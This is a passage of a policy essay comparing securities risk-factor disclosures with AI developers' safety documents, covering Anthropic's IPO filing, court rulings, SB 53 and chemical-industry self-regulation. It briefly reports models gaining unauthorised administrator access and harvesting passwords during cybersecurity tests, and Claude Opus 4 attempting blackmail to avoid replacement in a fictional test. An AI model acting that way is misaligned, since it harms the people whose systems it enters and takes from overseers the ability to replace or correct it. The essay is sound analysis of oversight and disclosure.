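Courts seem to reward length and vagueness. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines more than 500 court opinions. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's warnings because they were nearly identical to ones a higher court had accepted. When judges found warnings inadequate, the most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk.

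The researchers then analysed 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on the company's warnings. They compared companies a quarter of the way up the range for length with those three-quarters of the way up, and did the same for vagueness, holding other features constant. Judges were 7.6% less likely to find the longer warnings inadequate, and 13.7% less likely to find the vaguer ones inadequate. The researchers counted warnings as vaguer if they named fewer specific people, places, organisations, dates and amounts.

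These are correlations, and the long, vague warnings may have been better in some way the researchers did not measure. The result for length also weakened when they accounted for the subjects the warnings covered. But both results point in the opposite direction from what Congress said it wanted.

SEC staff review every public company's reports at least once every three years, and they write to companies whose disclosures seem inadequate. In data covering 33,725 company-years, companies that used more of their industry's standard phrases were less likely to get a letter about their risk factors. The difference was only about 0.5%, so fear of the SEC is a weak explanation for boilerplate. The letters tended to lengthen the lists of risks. In a sample of 200, staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 and to remove one in only 7.

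Accounting firms help spread the standard wording. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of clients' risk factors and SEC letters, and uses it to predict whether a draft will prompt a letter from the SEC.

Boilerplate does not always protect the company that uses it. Campbell and colleagues describe a lawsuit accusing the bank Credit Suisse of hiding its exposure to risky mortgages. The investors' lawyers relied heavily on a letter in which the SEC had criticised the bank's disclosures, including its risk factors. Credit Suisse settled for $70 million in 2011.

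In 2020, the SEC tried to make risk factors easier to use. A company whose list exceeds 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two pages, and it must put generic risks at the end under their own heading. Companies must also discuss "material" risks, not the "most significant" ones. The SEC hoped this would discourage trivial warnings. But it did not change the safe harbour, so lawyers had as much reason as before to include everything. An early review by Deloitte and the University of Southern California found that large companies' lists had generally become slightly longer.

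### Do investors learn anything?

A document written to protect its author can still contain information. Campbell and colleagues studied 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008, in which risk sections averaged 4,902 words, about a tenth of the report. Riskier companies wrote more, which would not have happened if companies had simply copied one another. By the study's estimates, a company with a share price one standard deviation more volatile than average wrote about 13% more words, and one with a debt burden one standard deviation higher than average wrote about 7% more.

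Companies also wrote more about the risks that applied to them. On average, 13% of a company's risk-related words concerned its finances. That share was about 7 percentage points higher for a company with debts equal to half its assets than for one with no debt. When a company's risk section was longer than expected for a company in its circumstances, its share price tended to fall around the publication date and to fluctuate more over the following year. This suggests that investors learned something new.

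Specific warnings seem more useful than general ones. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies named particular people, places, dates and amounts. Investors reacted more strongly to reports with more specific warnings, and financial analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks. Companies therefore face a conflict, because judges seem more likely to reject the wording that helps investors most.

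Investors can learn more from changes in a report's text than from the text itself. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with their own earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording substantially tended to do worse afterwards. Buying shares in the companies that changed least and betting against those that changed most would have beaten the market, after adjusting for risk. The effect was largest for changes to the risk factors section, at up to 1.88% a month. Investors hardly reacted when the reports came out, apparently because few compared them with the previous ones.

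Investors react faster when a company points out the change. Quarterly reports must include important updates to the risk factors in the last annual report. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with such updates had lower returns around the publication date than companies without them. New warnings can also reduce uncertainty. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* used option prices to estimate how much investors pay for protection against swings in a company's share price. Investors paid less when the company had made larger changes to its individual risk factors, perhaps because they knew better what to worry about.

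Other research suggests that risk sections have become less useful over time. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics, out of 150, that accounted for almost all of the growth. The reports also became more repetitive, more standardised and less specific. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that investors reacted less to unexpected risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. This is compatible with Campbell and colleagues' findings, because their data end in 2008. The new sections may have been informative at first and become less so as companies copied wording and rarely removed old warnings.

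Fear of lawsuits does not always produce bad disclosure, however. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared companies before and after the 2005 rule made risk disclosure compulsory. Before the rule, the companies most likely to be sued listed more risks, updated their wording more often and wrote more readably. Their warnings also revealed more about how risky the companies were. After the rule, the other companies improved and the difference shrank, and the warnings of the companies most likely to be sued were no longer more informative than the rest.

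### Warnings about things that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Two American cases have made this riskier.

In March 2018, staff at Google discovered that a flaw in the company's social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors in its annual report that privacy problems could harm its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said its risk factors had not changed significantly. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued. In 2021, a federal appeals court in California allowed the main claims to proceed, reasoning that a warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet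 later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

Facebook warned investors in early 2017 that its business could suffer if outsiders improperly obtained or misused its users' data. It had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that its warning was about future harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. In 2023, the same appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one. The Supreme Court heard arguments in the case but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding the question, which left the ruling in place.

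Both rulings let the lawsuits continue without deciding whether the company had committed fraud. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward companies. In a 2015 ruling on the restaurant company Yum! Brands, a federal appeals court in Ohio wrote that risk factors warn of future harm and do not describe the present.

The California rulings still give lawyers a reason to replace "could" with "has". They also make it riskier to reuse last year's list of risks without updating it, because an old warning can become misleading when circumstances change.

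### Anthropic's registration statement

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement for its initial public offering. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. That is more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public. But the quantum computer maker Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words, so the length of Anthropic's section may partly reflect a newer custom among technology companies. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

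The risks described in Anthropic's S-1 are less ordinary. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. These warnings are specific to AI, so a gun maker could not have copied them from a competitor's filing.

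Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was less impressed. He found much of the document repetitive and thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, while playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are extraordinary for a company's risk factors but milder than what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

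Some passages describe events that had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private information. A careful lawyer would want this included after the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, because warning only that models "could" break into systems, when some already had, might have misled investors.

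Anthropic also updated its warnings quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that on 2 November, a week after the first version, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Eight days later, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold. Investors who compared the two versions therefore got an early and specific warning. The strict law on public offerings probably encouraged this, because buyers could have sued if the company had expected to cross the threshold and said nothing. But Anthropic may have planned to disclose it anyway, because its policy is to publish its reasoning about such thresholds.

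### The same dangers in two kinds of document

Anthropic has described several of these dangers in its safety publications too, usually in more detail.

| Danger | What Anthropic told investors | What it published for people interested in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail by a model | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways "resembling blackmail" | In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs |
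| Help with dangerous weapons | The company would suffer "if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse" | Its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months |
| AI that speeds up AI research | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold | In August, AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two |

The blackmail example shows what readers lose when a company leaves out the details. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its researchers had given the model a job at a fictional company. Emails showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the version that produced the 84% blackmail rate, the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The researchers had deliberately left the model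 few ways besides blackmail to avoid being replaced.

Someone who knows only that models have done something "resembling blackmail" cannot tell whether this happened once or often, or whether a real person was the target. They might worry too much or too little. The system card gives enough detail for readers to judge for themselves and for critics to object that the scenario was artificial.

The warning to investors presents damaging misuse as a possibility, and anyone who read only that sentence would not learn that a safety filter had already been missing for months. But unlike Google's privacy flaw, the lapse was not secret, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its August risk report. A missing filter is also not evidence that anyone built a weapon, which is the kind of harm the warning concerns.

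The registration statement is more informative about money and incentives. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describes a September draft in which Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, and that the financial returns on its safety work are unclear. Anthropic also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as an inherent part of staying at the frontier. These disclosures help outsiders understand the pressure on a release decision, which they cannot see in a table of test scores.

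The two documents also cover different harms. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the registration statement treats harms mainly as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out much of the harm its products could do to everyone else. Risk factors are normally meant to describe risks to the company, but this makes them a poor substitute for a risk report, because a disaster that killed thousands of people without harming the company would hardly belong in them.

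### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Safety documents resemble risk factors. The company writes both, knows much more than its readers and does not have to state how likely each disaster is. In both, lawyers can copy wording that has already satisfied a regulator. As California, New York and Illinois begin to enforce similar rules, developers may settle on similar phrases, especially if officials compare each framework with those of other companies instead of checking whether it suits the developer's own models.

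The legal incentives differ, though. A company can answer an investor's complaint of being misled by pointing to its warning, but a published warning doesn't answer the complaint of someone injured in a cyberattack and may even count against the developer. Anthropic appears to recognise this problem. Chakravorti notes that the company told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

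A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a long list of dangers for a registration statement but a short or vague one for a system card. Some of the pressure on AI developers could lead them to withhold warnings instead of issuing the excessive number that investors receive.

System cards also contain test results, which are harder to turn into boilerplate. A warning that "AI could cause serious harm" is nearly impossible to disprove, but anyone with access to the model can check a claim about how many trick prompts it refuses. Boilerplate is more likely in the conclusions, where a developer can write that it is "confident" in its safeguards whatever the scores were.

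The largest difference between risk factors and system cards is who responds to a bad one. Share prices move when a company updates its risk factors, so researchers can measure whether investors learned anything. Investors who lose money can find lawyers to take their cases, and SEC staff regularly ask companies for missing details. These pressures have not eliminated boilerplate, and some have encouraged it, but they have made companies disclose risks they might have preferred to hide. The American state laws require no comparable routine review of system cards, except for the audits that Illinois will require. People put at risk by a weak system card may never learn that it was weak.

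Anthropic's public offering could narrow this difference, because investors can sue over false statements made outside financial reports. In a 1998 case about Carter-Wallace's medical journal advertisements for an epilepsy drug, a federal appeals court in New York held that investors could base a claim on false technical advertisements if market professionals had used them to value the company. A system card that misreported a safety test might also qualify. Investors would still have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the falsehood caused their losses. They could recover nothing for a dangerous omission that never affected the share price.

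## Can documents written for self-protection still make AI safer?

Investors learn something from risk warnings even when companies write them to protect themselves in court. Defenders of AI developers' risk documents think the public can benefit in a similar way. They argue that producing the documents, and other people's use of them, can improve decisions even at a company that mainly wants legal cover. This could happen in at least four ways, and each can fail.

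### Writing a report requires running tests

A developer cannot honestly publish a refusal rate without measuring it, so even a lawyer who wants a system card only for a future trial must ask engineers to run tests. The engineers may find a fault nobody was looking for. Several people then know about it, and one of them has to take responsibility for releasing the model anyway.

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a type of rule that requires a company to study its own risks and plan for them, but does not prescribe equipment or set a required level of safety. California's SB 53 is similar, since it requires developers to write and follow a safety framework but lets them set the thresholds.

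The weakness of these documents is that the developer chooses the tests and can choose easy ones. Preparing the documents also takes time that staff could have spent looking for faults that no report has to cover.

### A published rule gives people something to enforce

A capability threshold is an example of what Holden Karnofsky calls an "if-then commitment", under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and will delay releasing or developing AI if necessary to get them ready. Karnofsky's introduction to the idea, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), presents it as a way to prepare for possible future dangers without slowing development unnecessarily. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) noted significant interest in such commitments among industry leaders and governments. He has since joined Anthropic.

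People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects the promise to barely constrain the company, while someone who is worried gets a commitment to act if the danger arrives. Once the company publishes the promise, an employee who objects to a launch can cite it as well as a personal opinion. Outsiders can cite it too. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework containing them.

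However, people can enforce a rule only if they know the company has broken it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Employees are the most likely to know about a broken promise, but the law protects only some of them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who learns that colleagues skipped a promised test may not be protected. Companies can also discourage former employees from speaking out. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign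 agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause development if AI showed signs of deceiving people or pretending to share their goals. Models have since done these things or come close, yet development has continued. The post proposes that developers act as if they had made such promises years ago. One could reply that people in 2020 were only guessing which behaviour would turn out to be dangerous, and that the deception has often occurred in artificial tests. But the post identifies a real risk that developers will get used to each new ability and set the next threshold just beyond it.

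### Published evidence lets outsiders find mistakes

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain that this approach is meant to solve a problem of timing. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce some of that evidence in the meantime.

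A system card could therefore be useful even if it changed nothing at the company that published it. Legislators elsewhere and competitors whose models have the same fault could learn from it. The company's motives matter less here, because outsiders can check a test result the same way whether the company published it to inform people or to protect itself. METR was able to dispute Anthropic's reasoning about automated AI research because Anthropic had written it down.

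But outsiders can check only what they see. Johnston, a legal scholar writing about companies' environmental reports, points out that all companies have the same reasons to hide bad news and exaggerate good news. If they all do so, comparing their reports won't show which company is safest. Hiring outsiders to certify the reports doesn't solve this by itself, because readers then need a reason to trust the certifiers. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what the auditors do and what can go wrong.

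Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53 but recognise some of these gaps. They write that California needs to strengthen independent testing and make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

### One developer's practice can become everyone's duty

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on frameworks that developers had already written, and courts often consider industry practice when deciding whether a company was careless. A safeguard that one developer adopts to protect itself can therefore become one that judges and regulators expect from every developer.

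A company that already pays for a safeguard has a reason to want its competitors to pay for the same one. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". OpenAI may have thought the law was too weak, and it may also have wanted to look responsible while California was investigating the company. In either case, the public could benefit if the new safeguards were good.

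But rules based on what companies already do are unlikely to require much more. If no leading developer promises to pause when its safeguards fall behind, a court cannot cite such promises as normal practice. Standards can also fall, as they did when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

Close ties between companies and rule-makers may make this more likely. After working on the report *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Few people know enough to write such rules, but regulators who share the industry's habits may be slow to notice what the whole industry is failing to do.

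### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers better evidence than the AI industry because American plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987. Researchers can check whether pollution fell after rules about planning and self-regulation were introduced.

In the 1990s, 14 states required manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants covered by these laws with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. The covered plants reduced their total releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

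This is the most encouraging result for defenders of risk documents, because it suggests that requiring companies to plan can change their behaviour even if they set their own goals. The requirement may work less well for AI, because a factory that studies its waste may discover that it can save money by buying fewer chemicals, while an AI developer that studies its risks is more likely to find a reason to delay a product or pay for another safeguard.

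Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry's main American trade association, had a less encouraging record. The association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets and graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. No outsider had to check the results, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

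In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's chemical releases by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Companies with worse records were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. They were therefore confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but less sure that it had slowed it down.

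The researchers also compared how quickly companies cut their releases before and after 1990. The yearly reduction grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. One explanation is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies that had not joined. Another is that members had reported their pollution more fully at the start, which made them look dirtier than they were.

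Across the industry, releases weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half. Responsible Care could have appeared successful by publishing its members' falling emissions, although companies outside it were doing at least as well. AI developers' reports can mislead in the same way. If models get better at refusing dangerous requests, a developer may credit its safety framework for an improvement that would have happened without it.

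King and Lenox also suggested that membership could work as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company could cite it as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. The shared code could also act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. AI developers' frameworks could have the same effect if a careless developer could copy a careful one's wording.

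Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised Responsible Care for making compliance compulsory and adding audits, even if it had begun as a defensive move. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with helping to improve the programme.

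Responsible Care therefore shows that a programme created partly to protect an industry can become more demanding. But the government required members and non-members to report the same kind of data, which let outsiders show that the programme was not working. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so nobody has comparable figures for every company.

### When companies keep their promises

King and Lenox contrasted the chemical programme with one in the American nuclear industry that another researcher had judged very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators inspected one another through an industry body, but a government regulator could act if an operator ignored the results. The industry body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also easier to organise, because it had fewer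 companies and less competition.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such promises. They looked at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

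These findings suggest that Anthropic's commitment should be more reliable because it wrote its first framework before any law required one. But it later withdrew its most demanding promise, and American developers face little routine inspection. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes how founders and investors welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. If Short and Toffel's results apply to AI, self-policing will work less well where the government does not watch closely. California's investigation of OpenAI is not a substitute for routine inspection, because it began only after an incident.

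Pressure can also come from inside an organisation. In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure mostly for show, while officials continued to divide the money informally. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the official procedure. The new staff took the procedure seriously, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it.

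Something similar could happen at an AI developer. A company that wants a convincing risk report needs people who understand the risks, and many of them will object if managers ignore what they find. But they can change decisions only if they stay and gain authority. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. But two years later, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. Tilcsik's example is a single agency, so it shows that a procedure adopted for appearances can become real practice, but not how often this happens.

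### How fear of lawsuits can make developers less careful

A written warning can become evidence against the developer that wrote it, so fear of lawsuits may also make risk reviews worse. The developer might avoid a test that could reveal a fault, or describe the result so vaguely that neither a jury nor a manager could tell how serious the fault was.

A developer might also send the findings through its lawyers. American courts usually protect confidential communications between a company and its lawyers if their purpose is legal advice. The underlying facts are not protected, so opposing lawyers can still question an engineer about a fault, but they may never see the memo that explains it best. Confidentiality can also mean that fewer colleagues read the memo and have a chance to fix the fault.

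Meta, which develops AI, has suggested ways to reduce the legal risk of sensitive research in another part of its business. In 2025, the *Washington Post* reported allegations by current and former employees about the company's research into children's safety in virtual reality. Documents they gave to Congress showed that Meta had suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that their communications would be protected, and avoid terms such as "illegal" when describing their findings. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of the company since 2022.

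In a 2024 competition case, the federal judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail, including by training employees to copy lawyers into messages. Both cases show that large developers know how to limit what a court will see, though neither concerns tests of a new AI model.

The evidence about risk reviews themselves is less clear. Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risks could be used against it in court, yet it had already disclosed that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026 while California was investigating it. So fear of lawsuits has not stopped developers from publishing damaging information. But readers cannot tell from a public report which tests a developer chose not to run, and California alleges that OpenAI withheld details of incidents even from state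 investigators.

Not testing carries a legal risk too. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a worker exposed to asbestos, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must keep up with what experts know and test their products. A developer might therefore lose in court because it avoided an obvious test. Whether it runs the test depends on whether testing or not testing looks riskier.

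### When does it pay to test and report honestly?

A simple example with invented figures shows how legal rules can affect this choice. A developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault. A sound test costs $1 million and always finds the fault if it exists. Repairing the fault costs $30 million, mostly because of the delay. If the developer releases the model with the fault, it has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The developer could instead spend $500,000 on an easy test that every model passes.

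Testing is clearly worthwhile for society:

average cost of sound testing and repair = $1 million + 20% × $30 million = $7 million

average harm without testing = 20% × 10% × $1 billion = $20 million

But a developer rarely expects to pay for all the harm, because victims may be unable to trace it to the model or prove that the company was careless. Suppose a developer with no test records would pay $100 million on average if the harm occurred. Its decision then depends on how the law treats its records:

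- If records count only against the developer, it pays $500 million after harm if they show that it knew about the fault. Otherwise, it still pays $100 million.
- If any record counts as a defence, a developer that ran any test pays only $10 million after harm, even if the test was easy or the developer ignored the result.
- If the law penalises not testing, the developer pays a certain $10 million penalty unless it runs a sound test. After harm, it pays the same damages as when records count only against it.

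The table shows the developer's average cost in millions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Records count only against it | Any record is a defence | Not testing is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run no test | **2** | 2 | 12 |
| Run an easy test | 2.5 | **0.7** | 12.5 |
| Run a sound test and repair any fault | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| Run a sound test but release the model with any fault | 11 | 1.2 | 11 |

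When records count only against the developer, its cheapest choice is not to test for faults. If a test revealed a fault, the developer would repair it, because the repair costs $30 million and releasing the system with a known fault would cost $50 million on average. It skips the test to avoid having to pay for the repair.

If the law accepts any record of testing as a defence, a developer will run an easy test. The developer then gets legal protection with little effort, while the public faces the same danger as if there had been no test. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for certain disasters, proposed a rule close to this one.

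Only the penalty for not testing makes the sound test and repair the cheapest choice. The penalty has to be large enough:

penalty > cost of the test + average cost of repair − average damages without testing

In this example, the penalty must exceed $1 million + $6 million − $2 million, or $5 million. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which would not be enough. The European Union's maximum is much higher and could be enough, although regulators might impose less.

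Officials also have to recognise when a test is too easy. If they accepted an easy test as sound, the developer could avoid the penalty and pay only $2.5 million for the test. The yearly audits in Illinois may not prevent this if a developer has promised only easy tests.

If the developer had to pay for all the harm it causes, it would choose to test even without a separate penalty, because releasing the model untested would cost it $20 million on average. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the right company and the company can pay.

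None of this guarantees honest reporting, because a developer that runs a sound test and finds a fault could still hide the result. If nobody ever discovered this, it would expect to pay only $10 million in damages, compared with $30 million for the repair. Honesty becomes cheaper only if

chance of exposure × penalty for hiding the result > $20 million

If the chance of exposure is 25%, the penalty must exceed $80 million. Better protection for whistleblowers would raise the chance of exposure, so a smaller penalty could have the same effect.

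The model leaves out much of what might make a developer behave better, including its employees' consciences and the risk of losing customers after an accident. It also covers only faults the developer can fix before release. A developer has an extra reason not to test an AI system already in use, because the test may reveal that the developer has been endangering people for months.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried to deal with that problem by rewarding companies for coming forward. Under its audit policy, a company can avoid most of the penalty for a violation if it finds the violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company must still fix the damage, and the agency can still make it give up money it saved by breaking the law. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for developers that disclose and repair a fault, but not for those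 that merely record it.

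## What could an outsider observe that would tell the two functions apart?

Stronger penalties might make developers test more honestly, but outsiders still could not see what a developer would have done if the finding had been different. They can instead look for signs that are more likely to appear if reviews drive the developer's decisions than if they only create a record. Long documents and stated good intentions don't distinguish the two, because a company that only wants something to show a judge can produce both.

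### How much should a marker change someone's mind?

The strength of a marker is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(marker, if reviews drive decisions) ÷ P(marker, if reviews only build a record)

An outsider who observes a marker multiplies their existing odds that reviews drive decisions, rather than only build a record, by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises those odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means the marker doesn't help tell the two functions apart.

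The figures in this example are invented. An outsider starts out thinking that a developer's reviews are equally likely to drive its decisions or only to build a record, so the odds are 1 to 1. The developer then halts a launch at great cost because its model has crossed a published threshold. If 60% of developers whose reviews drive decisions would do this, and 15% of those whose reviews only build a record, the halt is four times as likely in the first group, and the odds become 4 to 1 that this developer's reviews drive its decisions.

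After the halt, the outsider is 80% confident that the developer's reviews drive decisions, which is odds of 4 to 1. The outsider then notices that the developer has reused its risk text unchanged from one model to the next. If 20% of developers whose reviews drive decisions would do this, and 60% of developers whose reviews only build a record, the outsider divides the odds by three. That leaves odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%.

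Multiplying works only if each marker adds new information. Suppose the developer also publishes the bad test result that led to the halt. On its own, a published bad result might triple the odds that reviews drive decisions, but most developers that halt a launch will explain why. If 90% of halting developers whose reviews drive decisions would publish the result, and 75% of those whose reviews only build a record would too, publication multiplies the odds by just 1.2. An outsider who counted only the halt and the published result, and multiplied by 3 instead of 1.2, would be 92% confident when the correct figure is 83%.

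These markers measure only the decision function and say little about how much legal protection a document gives.

### Decisions that cost the developer something

A developer that only wants a record has little reason to give up much money for it, so costly restraint is probably the strongest sign that reviews improve decisions, especially if a published threshold required the restraint. OpenAI's best-known cases each meet only part of this standard. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating came from a published threshold but delayed the model by only weeks. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but no published score required it to.

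Approvals mean more if the same review process sometimes produces a refusal. Outsiders can also look at how the developer treats results it doesn't like. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. METR, which saw the questions, found several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer to the key question was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so employees who put the chance at 1% or 49% would have given the same answer.

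Five participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those whose answers implied more risk, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard. It also agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had credibly reported the model automating research during months of public use. But rechecking only the worrying answers favours release, as it did under OpenAI's 2023 framework.

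A reviewer who can stop a release is harder to ignore than one who can only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticise a risk report but cannot block a release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests three designs for outside checks on whether a developer follows its framework. In the simplest design, a bad result does not delay any of the developer's actions. Even in the most demanding, the developer delays only certain actions until it complies in key areas.

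A reviewer's power to refuse is weaker evidence if nobody has used it, because the company may have chosen a reviewer who never will. But the power may also be unused because staff fix problems early, expecting the reviewer to refuse otherwise.

### Could the review have come out differently?

A review that ends after a decision cannot have influenced it. One that ends before the decision could have, but it could also be a formality that staff finished the day before a launch. Suppose 95% of developers whose reviews drive decisions finish them in time, as do 70% of developers whose reviews only build a record. Finishing late would then divide the odds that a developer's reviews drive decisions by 6, while finishing in time would multiply those odds by only about 1.4.

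METR began its review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and completed it on 27 April, by which time Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. The review might have influenced later models, but not that launch. Anthropic's current policy follows a similar order. Executives normally approve a risk report before the board sees it. When the policy calls for a full outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it usually seeks some outside feedback earlier, and hopes eventually to finish the full outside review before the board's review.

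A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. But Samadi (2026) points out in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that a threshold only describes a model unless the developer also states in the document what it will do when a model crosses it. A developer can also set the threshold so high that its next few models could not reach it.

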